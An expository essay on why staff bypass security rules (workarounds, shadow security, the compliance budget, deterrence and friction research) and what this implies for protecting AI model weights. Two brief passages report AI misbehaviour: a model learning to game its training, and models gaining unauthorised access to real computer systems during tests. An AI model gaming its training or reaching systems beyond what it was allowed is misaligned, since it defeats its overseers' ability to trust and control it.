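# Security workarounds by technical staff and what they imply for protecting AI model weights

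## Security workarounds and the protection of model weights

A security workaround is a way of getting work done that departs from a security rule or control, without intent to harm the organisation. Researchers have studied workarounds since the 1990s, mostly in offices, hospitals and software teams. Workarounds now also matter to companies that develop artificial intelligence, whose most valuable possession is their *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the files holding the weights can run the model, so the companies restrict access to them. These restrictions also apply to the researchers who work on the model.

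Suppose one of those researchers has to tell colleagues by Friday whether a model still in training has begun to cheat on its coding exercises. To check, the researcher must inspect a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model's weights from some point in training. The approved process is to request temporary access, get a second person's agreement, and then have a reviewer approve the analysis code before it runs in the protected environment where the checkpoint is stored. This takes three days, and it is already Wednesday afternoon. But a teammate left a copy of the same checkpoint on an ordinary research server after an earlier project, and the researcher could open it within minutes.

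The answer due on Friday is the researcher's *primary task*, the work for which an employer hires and judges a person, as opposed to the security steps around it. The three days are *friction*, meaning the time, effort, waiting and interruption that a control adds to the primary task. Opening the copy on the server would be a workaround, and the person who does it is a *non-malicious insider*, an authorised person who breaks a security rule for convenience or to finish work. Using the copy would not make the findings any worse, but the copy itself is a security risk. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) points out that thieves can still take the weights from a company with otherwise comprehensive security if less secure copies exist. Here, a thief who could not break into the protected environment could take the weights from the server instead.

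### Error, workaround, shadow security and theft

The same file can end up in the same wrong place for quite different reasons, and the remedies differ with the reasons.

An honest error differs from a workaround because nobody decides to break a rule. In March 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, included an internal debugging file in a routine update of its programming tool, Claude Code. The file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of the company's source code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). The archive held no weights. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release. Less burdensome rules would do little to prevent such an error, but an automatic check on outgoing packages might.

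Security workarounds are deliberate. Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*, analysed interviews with 118 employees of a large multinational company, and 13 of them described people using colleagues' accounts because their own access took so long to arrive. One said that a new team member had used other people's logins for about four months and was about to leave when their own access came through. A lecture on password hygiene would not have helped much, because the newcomer had no login of their own.

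The same study introduced the term *shadow security* for protective measures that employees devise themselves when they find the official ones unworkable. For example, thirty-seven participants wrote down passwords for systems they seldom used, then took some step to protect the paper. Shadow security usually combines a workaround with a home-made safeguard. The safeguard shows that the employee cares about the risk, but Kirlappos and colleagues concluded that such measures often fail to manage the organisation's risks adequately.

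Theft means taking an asset to benefit oneself or someone else, against the organisation's interest. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took thousands of pages of confidential information about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit Ding. Here too, the stolen material contained no weights. A jury convicted Ding of trade-secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft verdict stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and has appealed (MLex, *Former Google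 engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

Some behavior is hard to classify as either a workaround or shadow security. One employee in the study by Kirlappos and colleagues should have used an encrypted memory stick to move files but did not have one. The employee used an unencrypted stick and deleted the copy afterwards, admitting that this was imperfect but quicker than following the policy. Skipping the policy to save time makes this a workaround. Deleting the copy was the employee's own protective step, which makes it shadow security, though a weak example, because ordinary deletion tends to leave data recoverable and does not help if the stick is lost on the way. On balance it is better classed as a workaround, because the employee chose the method for convenience and protection was an afterthought, but another reader of the same interview could fairly call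 it shadow security.

Motive is even harder to determine when nobody interviews the person. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a few contractors at data-labelling firms who exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They took no weights. The episode somewhat resembles a workaround if they wanted a better tool for their jobs, but it is much closer to theft if they meant to sell the access. *Telemetry*, the automatic recording of what users and programs do, would look much the same in both cases. Kirlappos and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, note that widespread rule-breaking creates noise that makes signs of a real attack hard to detect. For example, if half a research team keeps stray copies of checkpoints, one more copy will not stand out.

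### What a copy of the weights is worth

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's weights repeatedly until the model performs well on its data. The finished weights contain the results of all that training, and those of leading models take up terabytes of storage. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Running a trained model, by contrast, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). To run the model, someone who has the weights needs only that computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

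A thief also escapes most of the protections around the model. The filters on user requests and model answers run on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the stolen file. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains, and a thief can try to remove them with further training.

Checkpoints make weights harder to protect, because a single training run can produce many of them and old ones remain useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company noticed one of its models learning to game its training, discarded three days of work and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behavior appeared. It could not have done this if it had deleted every old checkpoint as a precaution. A leaked early checkpoint may also be more dangerous than a leaked finished model, if it was saved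 before the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests.

A company cannot recall model weights once someone has copied them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this as a defining feature of open-weight releases, since a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. The Claude Code error gives an idea of how quickly copies can spread. Anthropic promptly withdrew the package, but by then people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*. A company can reset a leaked password within the hour, but it has no equivalent step for leaked weights, so a workaround that would be a minor lapse with most office data can do permanent damage with a checkpoint.

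In 2024, RAND counted at least one and arguably two cases in which a leading model had leaked beyond recovery. The two models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), however, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two statements are consistent if "theft" means a break-in and excludes leaks by people who had received the files legitimately, since in that case the known losses all came through people with permission.

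### Why researchers need to touch the weights

Most people who use a model don't need its weights, because they only send text in and get text back. The same is true of much of the work inside an AI company. RAND emphasizes that most uses don't require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a company can put a restricted interface in between. However, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI systems against the most capable states, lists training, fine-tuning, mechanistic interpretability and inference (running the model) as activities whose systems require direct access.

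Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights. Evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, and often requires only sending the model text and reading its replies. Worst-case testing is the exception. Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of such a model has to cover malicious fine-tuning. Evaluators must then do the harmful fine-tuning themselves, in safe conditions, and examine the resulting model.

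In mechanistic interpretability, researchers trace which of the numbers inside a model produce a given behaviour. Anthropic used methods of this kind in the summer of 2026, after several of its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, to investigate whether the models had understood that the systems were real. Debugging is the least orderly of these activities. When something goes wrong in a training run, the researcher compares checkpoints to find out when the problem started.

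Security friction slows debugging much more than evaluation. An evaluator can write a test in advance, submit it and come back the next day. A researcher who is debugging cannot plan every check in advance, because each result suggests what to check next. If every check requires an approval that takes an hour, an investigation with twenty checks involves twenty hours of waiting, while a fixed test involves one. A rule written with evaluations in mind can therefore seem mild to its author but be nearly unworkable for a colleague who is debugging.

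### The controls

*Weight-access rules* are the controls that determine who may read, run, alter or copy model weights, and how. Six types of control are common among them.

Removing standing access replaces permission that lasts until someone cancels it with permission for one task or a short time. This is why the researcher in the opening case had to file a request. Two-party authorization requires a second authorized person to approve an action, so that no one can copy the weights alone. Its value depends on the second person reviewing what they approve.

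Egress control limits what data, or how much, can leave a protected computing environment. Anthropic announced a control of this type in 2025 that uses the large size of model weights as a defence. A limit on transfer rate slows everyone in proportion to the size of their files, whatever their motives. Suppose a model fills one terabyte and the environment lets out one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than eleven days to extract the model, giving the company that long to detect the theft through its monitoring. A researcher exporting five gigabytes of measurements would wait about 83 minutes.

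Software allowlisting permits only programs on an approved list to run. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues proposes a strict version for the enclaves that hold the weights. Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature could run there. The draft would also ban interactive coding environments, in which a researcher types a command and sees the result at once.

Compartmentalisation divides systems and information so that each person can reach only the parts they need. One developer's version, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), consists of strong access controls and authentication around its models' training environments, code and parameters. An air gap means that the protected systems have no connection to the internet or any other external network. Thiergart and colleagues propose combining the two, with weight enclaves inside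 a larger air-gapped network.

### Two questions about the people behind the controls

Specialists disagree about how strictly to protect model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them 14 senior staff members at leading AI companies. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights without sharply cutting the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. At the higher levels of security, the most controversial measures were those that the experts expected to substantially harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Their estimates of the benefits and drawbacks varied widely, and RAND did not check them by observing researchers working under the rules.

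Evidence about workarounds can help answer two questions behind this dispute. The first is what people's past behaviour under burdensome security rules predicts for machine learning researchers whose access to weights is strictly limited. The second is which controls people keep following once the novelty has worn off and a deadline is close. The second question matters at least as much for security, because a strict rule that staff evade can leave a company worse off than a milder one they follow. Evasion leaves the company with unrecorded copies of the weights and a false belief that none exist.

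Most of the evidence on both questions comes from other occupations. The employees whom Kirlappos and colleagues studied worked in departments such as network maintenance, customer service, marketing and finance, and the wider literature focuses heavily on clinicians, office workers and software developers. None of them guarded a file that was extremely valuable and could not be taken back once leaked, and few had the technical skill of the people who train AI models. These differences could make workarounds more or less likely. A researcher who understands what a leaked checkpoint would mean has more reason than most employees to follow the rules, but is also better able than most to get around them.

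## Theories of why staff stop following security rules

In the 1990s, security departments tended to blame password violations on careless users. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) argued that the rules themselves caused much of the trouble. They collected 139 replies to an online questionnaire, about half of them from a technology company, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. The technology company was interested in the subject because resetting forgotten passwords was costing it money.

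Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share was probably higher. One employee blamed a rule that forced a new password every month. Such rules are meant to limit the damage from a stolen password. Many people coped with them by numbering their passwords (name1, name2, name3), but similar passwords are easy to confuse, so they wrote these down too, which made them easier to steal.

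The technology company also required individual passwords for work that teams did jointly. Staff thought this made no sense and wanted shared passwords. Adams and Sasse believed that people who keep having to work around a badly fitting rule like this may come to see all password controls as pointless. The security department then notices the violations, concludes that users are inherently insecure and introduces stricter controls, which take even more effort to follow. Adams and Sasse called this a vicious circle, though they inferred it from interviews and did not observe it over time.

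Carelessness is a poor explanation for the findings at the construction firm. Security there was weak and the threats were obvious, but staff took exemplary care of their own passwords.

### The compliance budget

Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) later developed Sasse's argument in *The Compliance Budget*, for which they interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. They concluded that employees have a *compliance budget*, a limited amount of effort they will put into security before they stop complying.

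When deciding whether to follow a security rule, employees first weigh the drawbacks and benefits for themselves. Using an encrypted memory stick might take a few extra minutes, and the only benefit to the employee may be that nobody complains. Expected drawbacks matter as well as actual ones, so someone who remembers a slow approval process may avoid it without trying it again. Employees also consider the organisation. They may put up with a nuisance because they believe it protects the company, or skip it because they believe a missed deadline would hurt the company more.

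These burdens add up. A password change, a training module and an access request may come from three different departments, each of which considers its own demand small, but the same person has to meet all three. Beautement and colleagues found that people comply until the total burden reaches a certain point, after which compliance declines. The control that takes someone past that point may just be the latest one added, rather than the most burdensome.

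In a hypothetical example, a researcher tolerates 30 minutes of security effort a day. Fixed daily steps, such as logging in to the protected environment, take 10 minutes, and each inspection of a checkpoint takes another 6. Three inspections bring the total to 28 minutes, and the researcher complies. A fourth brings it to 34, so the theory predicts a workaround, even though the fourth inspection takes no more effort than the first.

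The company could remove the fixed steps, which would cut the total for four inspections to 24 minutes, or halve the time per inspection to 3 minutes, which would cut it to 22. Either change restores compliance. The second is slightly better on busy days because it allows six inspections instead of five. If a deadline reduces the researcher's tolerance to 20 minutes, the company would have to make both changes, which would bring the total down to 12.

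Some evidence suggests that deadlines affect people in this way. *“Comply or Die” Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) reports a survey of 1,256 employees of an energy company. In one scenario, a team with a deadline approaching had to share a large set of files, but some members lacked permission to open them, and getting permission took about a week. The largest share of employees, 32.6%, chose to email the restricted files to the whole group's mailing list. The same people rated this as the second riskiest option. In their comments, most described the consequences of not finishing the work as definite and severe, and the security risk as only potential. But all four options broke the rules, so the survey did not measure how many people would have waited the week.

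### When refusing advice is rational

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that people who ignore security advice are often making the right decision. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) compares the effort everyone spends following advice with the harm it prevents for a few. Suppose each victim of an attack suffers harm *H*, and following some advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δ*p*. The expected yearly benefit is then Δ*p* × *H*. If the effort of following the advice for a year is worth more than that, the advice does more harm than good.

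Following security advice can be worth very little of a user's time. Herley imagined an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. The average loss across all users is 6 minutes a year, or 0.98 seconds a day. Advice that took each user longer than that to follow would waste time overall, even if it prevented every attack.

Herley's real example was phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords. Herley put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, which is 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online, or less than three minutes' pay at the minimum wage. If all those adults spent a minute a day checking web addresses, their time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, about 265 times the losses. Banks usually refunded the victims, so users had little to gain from checking even if it worked.

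This reasoning works only if the harm is modest and somebody knows roughly how common it is, and neither is true of a leaked checkpoint. But Herley's point about refunds applies more widely. A control can be worthwhile for a company but not for the employee, who spends time on it and would bear little of the loss.

### Punishment, fear and excuses

Much of the research on security compliance uses theories from criminology and psychology rather than the compliance budget. These theories differ from it and from one another on what happens when a company enforces its rules more strictly.

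Of these theories, deterrence theory gives the most reason to expect enforcement to work. It holds that people break fewer rules when they expect punishment to be severe, certain and quick. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies, covering 10,547 observations, and found that all three expectations were associated with better compliance. Informal sanctions, such as losing colleagues' respect, mattered about as much as formal ones.

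The link was weaker for non-malicious behaviour, which is the kind that matters for workarounds. Trang and Brendel had expected this, reasoning that people without a malicious motive do not necessarily weigh benefits and drawbacks before they break a rule, so the threat of punishment influences them less. This conflicts with the compliance budget, which holds that ordinary employees constantly weigh the two. The weaker link could also mean that employees do weigh them, but that a remote chance of punishment matters little to them compared with the certainty of being delayed by following the rule. The comparison with malicious behaviour is also imprecise, because only one study in the set dealt with clearly malicious behaviour, and Trang and Brendel merged it with partly malicious cases such as unauthorised access.

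Individual studies disagree a good deal. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022. Among them is another meta-analysis, by Cram and colleagues in 2019, which found medium-sized effects (between 0.30 and 0.50) for both the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment. But in a 2010 survey by Li and colleagues, employees with moderate or strong personal objections to misusing the internet became less willing to comply when they faced the prospect of harsh sanctions. Silic and colleagues found in 2017 that neither sanctions nor shame deterred people from intending to use *shadow IT*, meaning hardware, software or services that the organisation has not approved or does not know about.

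Of the 53 publications, 49 relied entirely on what people reported about themselves. Trang and Brendel also left out effects from experiments that varied the sanctions, so their result is a correlation. It shows that people who expect punishment also report complying, but it does not show that a company could improve compliance by threatening more.

Companies often don't carry out their threats to punish staff who break security rules. Kirlappos and colleagues mention a company that one of the 2013 paper's three authors had studied. It publicly declared that any breach of its main security rules was grounds for instant dismissal, but enforcing this would have meant dismissing half its workforce every month. The case suggests that a company cannot make punishment certain while its rules are so hard to follow that half the staff break them. It hardly refutes deterrence theory, though, because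 staff who see daily violations go unpunished have no reason to expect punishment.

Strict monitoring can also have unwanted effects. *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior* (Jiang, Siponen and colleagues, 2023) studied employees under internet monitoring in a real workplace. The effect on personal browsing did not last, but the side effect on employees' willingness to do more than their jobs required did. Personal browsing isn't a workaround, since nobody does it to finish their work, but the study followed people over time, which surveys rarely do.

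Health psychologists developed protection motivation theory to explain why people do or don't protect themselves from illness. Applied to security, it holds that people take a precaution if they think the threat is serious and likely, and if they believe the precaution works, is within their ability and is not too burdensome. The theory implies that stricter enforcement achieves little by itself, because it changes none of those beliefs, and that a company would do better to explain the threat and make the precaution easier. The construction workers who looked after their passwords because they could see the danger fit this theory well.

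Companies try to create the same awareness with *fear appeals*, messages that describe a threat and how to avoid it. *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) is a two-stage meta-analysis of this research, which it describes as fragmented and sometimes conflicting. Researchers have extended protection motivation theory in many ways, so two studies of "protection motivation" may not test the same thing.

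Protection motivation theory and the compliance budget both consider how burdensome a precaution is, but they differ on what happens when an unrelated control becomes more burdensome. If the compliance budget is right, people should become more likely to skip the precaution. Protection motivation theory gives no reason to expect this, because the threat and the precaution have not changed.

*Neutralisation* means the excuses people make to themselves so that they can break a rule without feeling guilty. Typical excuses are that nobody will be harmed or that there was no choice. If such excuses are what allow violations, harsher penalties will do little while the excuses remain available. A rule that makes a deadline impossible to meet gives staff a very good excuse. Barlow, Warkentin and colleagues (2013) noted in *Don't make excuses! Discouraging neutralization to reduce IT policy violation*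 that excuses often predict violations better than sanctions do. In a 2010 survey by Siponen and Vance, sanctions no longer had a significant effect once the analysis included neutralisation.

It is difficult to tell an excuse from an explanation. An employee who says "I had no choice, the access request takes a week" may be making an excuse or describing the access request accurately. Timing also matters, because an excuse that someone thought of after the violation cannot have caused it. Hsu, Cheng and Chang-Chien (2023), in *The Effect of Neutralization*, argued that people mainly deny that the act is deviant before they commit it, and mainly deny that they were responsible afterwards. Vestman (2020), in a thesis on how employees explain their own breaches, concluded that employees do not necessarily use neutralisation at all.

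### Whether the budget is more than a metaphor

Beautement and colleagues recommended that companies manage the compliance budget like any financial budget. But a company knows the size of a financial budget before anyone spends it, whereas it discovers the size of the compliance budget only when somebody stops complying. The theory therefore risks being circular, because if every workaround counts as proof that the budget had run out, no observation could contradict the theory.

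A company can measure part of the budget. *By revisiting security training through economics principles*, a post on the security blog Bentham's Gaze, proposes documenting employees' "security diet" to find out where their security time goes. This would show how much time people spend on security but not the most they would be willing to spend. To find that limit, a company would have to vary the burden, note the point at which people begin to skip steps, and test whether it predicts what other people do. Seventeen interviews can show which burdens employees care about, but not how many minutes they will accept.

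Minutes lost may also be a poor measure of the burden a security rule puts on staff. An hour's wait for an approval disrupts little if there is other work to do, while six ten-minute interruptions can ruin an afternoon. Burdens can also compound. The numbered passwords that Adams and Sasse described interfered with one another in memory, so each new one made the old ones harder to recall.

It is also unclear whether people have one budget for security effort or several. Herley assumed a single budget, so that a user who has exhausted it can take on new advice only by dropping some old advice. An employer could test this by making one control more burdensome and checking whether compliance with an unrelated control falls. Adams and Sasse's study offers hints in both directions. They found that frustration with one password rule spread to others, as a single budget would predict. But they attributed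 the spread to lost respect for security, which, unlike spare effort, might not return when the burden eases. They also found that users took care over systems they considered sensitive and neglected others as "not important enough", which looks more like deciding in advance what deserves effort than complying until a single budget runs out.

Some workarounds have nothing to do with a limited budget for effort. At the energy company, Kirlappos and colleagues met employees who kept sensitive files on their laptops because they thought the Windows password protected the files, when it only controlled who could log in. Others could not comply because the encrypted sticks that the company issued were too small for their files. In a doctoral thesis, Kirlappos (2016) also found that some employees who give up on an official control improvise their own shadow security in its place.

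The idea of a budget is therefore most useful as a reason to add up the total burden on each person, which no single department would otherwise see. A figure like the 30 minutes in the example above is only an illustration until somebody measures the real one.

### The case for deliberate friction

In the compliance budget, friction is only a burden. Some researchers recommend adding it on purpose, because a small obstacle can make people stop and think. *Security Authentication as Protective Friction* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work, including a 2016 paper in which Cox and colleagues argued that small intentional obstacles can interrupt automatic behaviour and reduce data-entry errors. In 2020 Distler and co-authors applied the idea to security in their Framework of Security-Enhancing Friction. They argued that designers can use friction systematically to help people act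 more securely, and that the result depends on how people experience the friction as well as on whether it is present.

Tests of the idea are encouraging but mostly indirect. Mejtoft and colleagues found in 2019 that participants preferred a mobile application with added friction to one without it, and were more satisfied when they clearly understood the goal of the task. But satisfaction with an app is very different from secure behaviour at work. A more relevant 2023 meta-analysis by Lee and Kim indicated that deliberate obstacles can improve decisions when people understand what the obstacles are for.

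Pan and colleagues plan to test this with users of a government credit platform in Shenzhen, China. They expect identity checks to reassure users about privacy but also to require effort. They also expect confident users to worry less about the risks but to find the checks as laborious as everyone else does. If so, understanding the purpose of friction helps people accept it, since skill with computers does not make the checks any shorter. The project has not yet produced results.

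Some of the best evidence comes from Glassman and colleagues' 2015 study of an office internet filter. The study, which appears in *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, used archival data to compare three ways of limiting personal browsing: blocking sites, setting a quota and asking for confirmation. Asking for confirmation worked best, although it was the only one that left the choice to the employee. But these employees were not trying to finish urgent work, and someone facing a deadline might click through without thinking.

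People learn to click through warnings that are usually wrong. Web browsers warn users when a site's security certificate has a problem, but Herley found no evidence that these warnings had ever saved a user from harm. Legitimate sites with expired or badly configured certificates caused almost all of them. Herley cited research by Sunshine and colleagues, who found that repeated warnings in effect train users to ignore them.

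The case for deliberate friction is therefore compatible with the compliance budget if the friction is rare and people can see the point of it. A researcher might copy a checkpoint out of the protected environment twice a year, so a confirmation prompt before each copy would use up almost none of the budget. The same prompt before each of four inspections a day would use up much more, and the researcher would probably stop reading it within a week.

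## Interviews with employees who improvise their own security

Much of the evidence on shadow security comes from the energy company where many staff said they would email restricted files to meet a deadline. For their 2014 study, Kirlappos and colleagues used interviews with employees in its American and British offices. The company advertised the interviews in its email newsletter, and the researchers scheduled the first 120 people who replied. They analysed 118 interviews, each about 50 minutes long. Participants received the equivalent of $40.

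The company's chief information security officer encouraged staff to take part and promised that nobody would identify them or follow up on what they said. The interviewers asked about security policies in general and discussed violations only if the participant raised them first. Participants were probably more candid than they would have been with an internal auditor, although the volunteers may have had stronger feelings about security than colleagues who ignored the newsletter.

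The interviews offer little evidence that workarounds come from indifference. All 118 participants understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active measures to protect it. Fifteen acted securely without knowing of any policy that required it. Some also policed one another. One participant's teammate would swap the mouse buttons and turn the screen upside down on any computer left unlocked. The number who took active measures is probably lower than 108, though, since few people would tell an interviewer that they do nothing to protect their employer's data.

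### Why they departed from the rules

In an earlier analysis of interviews at the same company, published in 2013, Kirlappos and colleagues sorted the reasons for non-compliance into three groups. Some employees could have complied but thought it took too much time or effort. Others underestimated the risk, and rarely considered, for example, that a personal memory stick might bring malicious software into the company. A third group could not comply, such as those who kept files on their laptops because their network drive was full. A talk about malicious software might change how people use memory sticks, but employees with full network drives would still need more storage.

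The 2014 study gives more detail, with participants in 47 interviews describing security measures that slowed them down. Twelve people kept working copies of files on their laptops because of problems with the secure connection to the company network. Slow IT support sometimes forced 38 to find their own solutions. The clearest example came from the 13 who described colleagues sharing accounts while they waited for access. One employee who was away for a month gave a colleague access to their email account because nobody else could deal with the work arriving there.

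Security had blocked a task altogether for 53 participants, for instance when a filter stopped documents they were expecting from outside the company. 43 people responded to such blocks with practices the company had not prescribed. One carried two company laptops, a locked-down one for everyday work and an open one for technical software. Kirlappos and colleagues warned that someone who tires of carrying both may take only the open one and do everything on it.

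Nineteen participants said they complied because doing so took little effort or came with something they had to do anyway. In a new wing with shared desks, nobody could leave papers out overnight because someone else might have the desk in the morning, so employees cleared their desks without having to remember the clear-desk policy. Someone who locks a screen because it takes a second might still borrow a password when getting access takes weeks, so these 19 were not necessarily more obedient than the 43.

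### From a blocked task to a team habit

The interviews suggest how a single workaround can become a team's normal way of working. It starts with a blocked task, such as when a new team member cannot open a system the job requires. The employee asks for help, and the answer comes late or not at all. In a first set of 30 interviews at the energy company, which Kirlappos analysed separately in the 2016 thesis, half the participants criticised the IT helpdesk as slow, unreliable or useless, or preferred to avoid it.

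Reporting a security problem could be just as discouraging. One employee reported that a contractor had received a laptop that still held a director's files, and felt that nobody listened. Eight of the 118 participants said their reports seemed to go unnoticed, and 13 others saw no attempt to improve security. Employees who no longer expect the security department to act have little reason to consult it about their next problem.

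Kirlappos and Sasse (2015), in *Fixing Security Together*, reanalysed 208 interviews from an energy company and a second organisation, and concluded that many workarounds are acts of cooperation. Lending a password to someone who is locked out is a favour that the lender may need returned later, and refusing can seem like an accusation. One participant felt it was rude to close a secure door in a colleague's face, even though the rules forbade letting people follow you through. Breaking a rule together also builds trust, which makes the next favour easier to ask for. A threat of punishment therefore has to outweigh both the inconvenience of complying and the wish not to let a colleague down.

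A manager could stop a security workaround but often lets it continue. In the 2014 study, 29 participants said that managers at their company controlled access to data, and 57 said that they made sense of security messages by discussing them with their manager or colleagues. Yet the three managers who took part had received no security training, and one admitted that the behaviour they prescribed was based on their own beliefs rather than company directives.

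Managers also had reasons to tolerate workarounds. Kirlappos and colleagues argued in 2013 that companies are complicit when they reward staff for productivity but not security, leave obstructive controls in place and rarely carry out their threats. Some managers openly accepted that people new to a project would use someone else's login until their own access came through. An employee whose manager accepts this can reasonably conclude that the company permits it, even if it breaks the written policy.

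In the last step, the workaround becomes a habit. One participant recalled that the first trick colleagues taught them was how to receive attachments that the email filter would have blocked. Earlier research by Weirich and Sasse, cited by Kirlappos and Sasse, found that newcomers copy their immediate team's security behaviour even after formal training, because they want to fit in. Someone who learns a workaround in their first week may never try the official route. If an AI company speeds up a slow approval process after a year, some of its newer researchers may not notice, because they have only used the copy on the shared server.

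The researchers pieced this sequence together from many people's accounts and did not follow any team while a habit formed. The evidence is also stronger for some steps than for others. Far more participants complained about slow IT support than about ignored reports, so a faster helpdesk might prevent more workarounds than a more attentive security department.

### Why the counts are not rates

Kirlappos's thesis reports very different numbers from the same 118 interviews, so 13 out of 118 can't be taken to mean that 11% of employees shared accounts.

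| What participants described | 2014 study | 2016 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Complying because it took little effort | 19 | 47 |
| Security slowing their work | 47 | 88 |
| Employees using colleagues' accounts | 13 | 61 |
| Unprescribed practices after a block | 43 | 7 |
| Reports of problems going unnoticed | 8 | 8 |

The employees' statements were the same in both cases, so the differences must come from how the researchers sorted them. The drop from 43 to 7 is probably due to a change in definition. In the thesis, the 7 are people who got around email and website filters, while a separate group of 83 stored files locally or shared them by email and memory stick because of problems such as poor connections and full drives. The rise from 13 to 61 is harder to explain, and it means that half the participants, rather than a minority, described sharing accounts.

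Consistent sorting would not turn the counts into rates either, because the conversations were open-ended and each participant discussed on average about 20 of the 47 themes that Kirlappos identified. If someone did not mention account sharing, it may never have happened around them, or the subject may not have come up. If it came up in only 26 interviews, for example, 13 people would be half of those who discussed it, not 11%. Kirlappos concluded that the counts probably understate how common the behaviours were.

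The counts also don't measure frequency. An employee who lent a password once, years ago, counts the same as one who lends it every week. And because some participants were describing their colleagues, several may have been referring to the same shared account.

The percentages in the 2013 paper need similar care. Kirlappos and colleagues reported that 50% of employees shared passwords and that 53% had used personal, unencrypted memory sticks for data they considered sensitive. Their findings come from a subset of the interviews, apparently the 30 that Kirlappos later described in the thesis. If so, 53% means 16 people, which shows that the practice was not isolated, but the sample is too small to estimate how many of the company's employees did it.

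Surveys ask everyone the same questions, so they avoid the problem of subjects that never came up in an interview. The thesis draws on surveys of 1,488 employees at the energy company and 641 at a second company. In one scenario, a contractor who used to be a colleague presses an employee for commercially sensitive information without going through the official request procedure. Of the 359 people who answered, 79% chose a small act of shadow security: they would send the file with a password on it and withhold the password until they had spoken to their manager. However, the survey did not offer refusal as an answer, a limitation it shares with the file-sharing scenario.

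### A second company and later research

*"Shadow Security" as a Tool for the Learning Organization* (2015) reported a new interview study, which found more shadow security practices at an organisation other than the energy company. Kirlappos's thesis gave detailed results from 82 interviews at a second company, where some controls worked better. Forty-three participants said that new access came through quickly, which reduced the need to share passwords. The company also supplied a password manager, and 38 people said it meant they didn't have to write passwords down.

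The password manager did not work with every system, as 52 participants pointed out, so people wrote down the remaining passwords and devised ways to protect the list. The secure remote connection was good, but network storage was scarce, so some employees backed up their work on personal drives. Because setting up team access to the official file-sharing system was troublesome, 64 people shared files by email or through outside services such as Dropbox. Kirlappos concluded that a poorly planned fix can change the nature of a problem without removing it.

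This comparison suggests that quick access reduces account sharing, but it is not a before-and-after test, and the two companies differed in other ways. The research group also asked similar questions at both companies, so the agreement between the two sets of answers is weaker evidence than an independent replication would be.

For *Beyond the Office Walls* (2024), Alromaih, Flechais and Chalhoub interviewed 20 people who worked remotely for all or part of the week. They phrased sensitive questions indirectly so that participants could answer from another person's point of view. They concluded that remote workers compare their employer's rules with their own idea of good security, formed from past incidents, outside advice and experience with other technology. How well the two match influences whether workers comply, ignore the rules or improvise.

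On this account, shadow security can arise from friction, but a person may also replace a rule because they consider it inappropriate. This matters for technically skilled staff, who are likely to have their own firm ideas about security. The study was small, its participants were relatively young, and it was not designed to estimate how common each response is.

### Learning from improvised security without trusting it

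Kirlappos and colleagues advised companies to learn from shadow security instead of trying to eliminate it. They recommended simplifying controls, measuring how each control affects people's work once introduced, training managers, and involving staff in the design of controls. They also warned that shadow security creates a false sense of security, because employees who believe they are protecting the company may have misunderstood the risk.

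The advice and the warning are compatible because a workaround is good evidence of where a control obstructs work but poor evidence of what should replace it. Several participants changed their password after lending it to someone. This stops the borrower from logging in again, but the borrower keeps any files already copied, and the system's records will attribute the borrower's actions to the lender. A company that learned from this case would make temporary access quick to obtain, rather than adopt lending followed by a password change as its official procedure.

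In the thesis, Kirlappos argued that when employees will not follow an official control, shadow security (their home-made safeguards) protects the company better than plain non-compliance. That is a fair defence of an employee who locks up a list of passwords. It is weaker for a researcher who copies a checkpoint to an ordinary server and deletes it the same evening, because a thief could have taken the file before it was deleted.

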